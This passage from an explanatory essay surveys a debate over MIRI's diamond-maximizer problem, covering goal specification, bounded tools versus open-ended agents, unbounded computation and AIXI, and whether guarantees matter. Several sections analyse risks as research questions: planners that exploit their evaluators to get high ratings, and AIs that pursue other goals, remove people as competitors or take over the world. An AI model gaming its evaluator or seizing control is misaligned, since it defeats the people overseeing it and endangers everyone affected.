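A defender answered that the problem is about getting a specific goal into an AI, and that building a stable maximizer is only part of it. The critic then proposed a version in which the agent may maximize any physical structure, as long as it is the same structure every time and not an internal measurement that correlated with the structure in the past. The defender expected this to be easier but did not think anyone had solved it. That version might be a better place to start than diamond. If researchers couldn't solve it, they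 would know that the difficulty was in tying any goal to the world, before they tried to choose a particular one.

### As much as possible, or plenty?

An engineer in the same debate couldn't see why anyone would ask for a maximizer. To make a lot of diamond, the engineer would give an AI a series of small jobs, such as planning a factory, ordering the equipment, supervising a day's construction and cleaning a machine. A separate program would block any job that the AI hadn't shown it could do. Fences and timers would limit the damage from accidents, as they do for other industrial machinery.

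The defender agreed that a sensible developer would work much like this, using the weakest AI that could do each job, but said that other people would build stronger systems once they could, because they misunderstood the risks or didn't care. The defender knew of no way to use AI against that danger without making the AI dangerously powerful. A critic replied that dividing work into small jobs was about building reliable tools and had little to do with giving an AI values. The critic compared using a powerful AI to stop dangerous AI research with releasing a virus that made people less likely to study dangerous viruses.

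The case for studying open-ended agents therefore depends partly on what we expect other developers to do. Someone who expects society to manage with limited tools has less reason to care about the diamond problem.

Another objection was that ordinary programs already optimize simple goals without causing trouble. Google Maps looks for the shortest route, but it will never take over construction equipment and build a bridge to shorten the route, because its programmers gave it a fixed method for finding routes. A diamond maximizer has to invent its own methods, so the example only shows how to avoid the problem.

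If the goal is to make diamond, an agent that also has other goals is usually good enough as long as it makes plenty, since its other activities need not harm the diamonds it has made. Partial success with human welfare might be much less valuable. An agent that devoted 1% of its resources to helping people could still ruin the Earth for the sake of its other goals, unless the part of it that cared about people was strong enough to prevent this. Turner's claim that an AI can be good without being a perfect maximizer may still be right, but a diamond agent can't show it, because making diamond is so easy to combine with other goals.

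### Does unlimited computation mislead?

*Unbounded analysis* defends the assumption of unlimited computing power with a story about Edgar Allan Poe. In 1836 Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, while nothing in chess determines the opponent's next move. Poe hadn't thought of searching through every possible reply. A faster machine would not have helped him, because he was confused about what the machine had to do.

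By this argument, anyone who can't describe a solution that uses unlimited computing power can't have one that uses less. That is true, but it doesn't show which solution to look for first. If trainers found a practical method that produced a diamond maximizer, it would also work on a computer with unlimited power, and they could try to understand it afterwards.

*Unbounded analysis* also warns about the method's weaknesses. Nobody can run the programs, so mistakes are harder to catch. A researcher may also simplify away the thing that needed explaining. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor it can trust, and the researcher assumes the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The agent then has to be larger than its successor, so the answer doesn't show how an agent could build an equal or improve itself. The unreflective diamond maximizer involves the same simplification, because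 it simulates its helpers. That is reasonable for studying ontology identification alone, but a solution would not show how to trust a more capable helper.

Another mistake is to use a symbol for the confusing part and leave it unexplained. A researcher might extend AIXI's formula with a term for the value of any damage to the agent's own hardware, without saying how to calculate that value. Writing "the amount of diamond" into the formula would be the same mistake. The test in *Unbounded analysis* is therefore whether someone could write the program, even if no computer could run it.

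Turner's main complaint is that assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to imagine an agent that rates every possible plan and picks the one with the highest rating. Such an agent will find plans that its evaluator mistakenly rates highly. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that an equally intelligent planner couldn't exploit, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent than the planner.

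Turner noticed that choosing a simpler goal hardly helps. A superintelligent planner searching for the highest rating would exploit a rule for petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry as readily as one for making diamonds. Yudkowsky thought the complexity of human values was not the only cause of such difficulties, while Turner took them as a sign that the design was at fault. Both could be partly right, since exhaustive search can fool an evaluator, and even without that problem AIXI would still need some way to identify diamond.

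Another researcher pointed out an exception to Turner's claim. Searching every plan does no harm if the rating is 1 for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. The difficulty appears when people want the agent to find a good plan they couldn't have written down themselves, which is the reason for building a diamond maximizer.

A critic of Turner replied that any intelligent agent searches hard for something, and the results will be bad if that thing is slightly wrong. An agent that tries to get high ratings may fool the evaluator, and an agent with values of its own may have the wrong ones. Turner would have to compare these two risks to show that the second design is safer, and the critic thought Turner's essay had examined only one.

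Other researchers object that assuming unlimited computing power leaves out something essential about intelligence. One argued that this assumption in AIXI is cheating, and that theories of minds with limited resources explain facts about real thinking that theories of unlimited minds either can't explain or dismiss as irrational. If good values depend on how an agent decides what to think about, a model in which it thinks about everything will omit that decision.

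Turner's objection is strongest against the unreflective version of the problem. In the full version, a vast computer makes exhaustive search possible but doesn't require it, so a defender could keep the computer and give up the exhaustive search.

### Does anyone need a guarantee?

In the dialogue, Beth rejects reading Soares's words "definitely" and "reliably" as a demand for mathematical proof that nothing will go wrong. She says that no theorem can make anyone certain where a physical rocket will land. She is trying to raise the chance of success from close to zero, not from 99% to 100%. If she could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might be able to add steering jets and get it there in practice.

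Beth wants mathematics mainly because it lets people find mistakes. If someone's design is vague enough, they can answer every criticism by saying their rocket won't do that. With an exact description, two people can work out what the rocket would do and agree that one of them was wrong.

Turner replied to Soares that a method can work before anyone understands the result. Advising someone to use deep learning to recognize pictures doesn't tell them which features the network will detect or how to write better ones by hand, but it was still good advice because trained networks outperformed the features that experts had designed. If someone had specific reasons to expect a training process to produce an agent that made lots of real diamonds, Turner would count that as progress even if nobody could explain how the agent worked.

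The comparison supports the early part of Turner's story better than the end. Researchers could trust image networks because they could test them on huge numbers of new pictures, and a mistake in a test did little harm. Trainers could also repeat the early part many times, but they could not run repeated trials of an agent taking control of the world and rewriting its own goals. For that stage they would need some understanding of why the goal would survive, though that understanding might come from a theory of how trained networks form values rather than from a solution to MIRI's problem.

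### Could a solution do harm?

One participant in the forum debate doubted that anyone should want to solve the problem. They argued that if nobody could give an AI a fixed goal, it would keep drifting between goals and never carry out a plan to take over the world, so learning to give AIs fixed goals would make them dangerous. Another participant agreed that this research makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and that only research into which goals to choose can change the balance between them.

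Others replied that an AI's goals might stop drifting even if its makers can't choose them. The AI might settle on a goal of its own, even temporarily, and remove people as competitors. If so, refusing to study the problem would leave the goal to chance without preventing the danger. But the worry does apply to a complete solution, because a method that could make an AI pursue diamond and nothing else would probably work for many other goals, including harmful ones, and the diamond problem doesn't address who would choose them.
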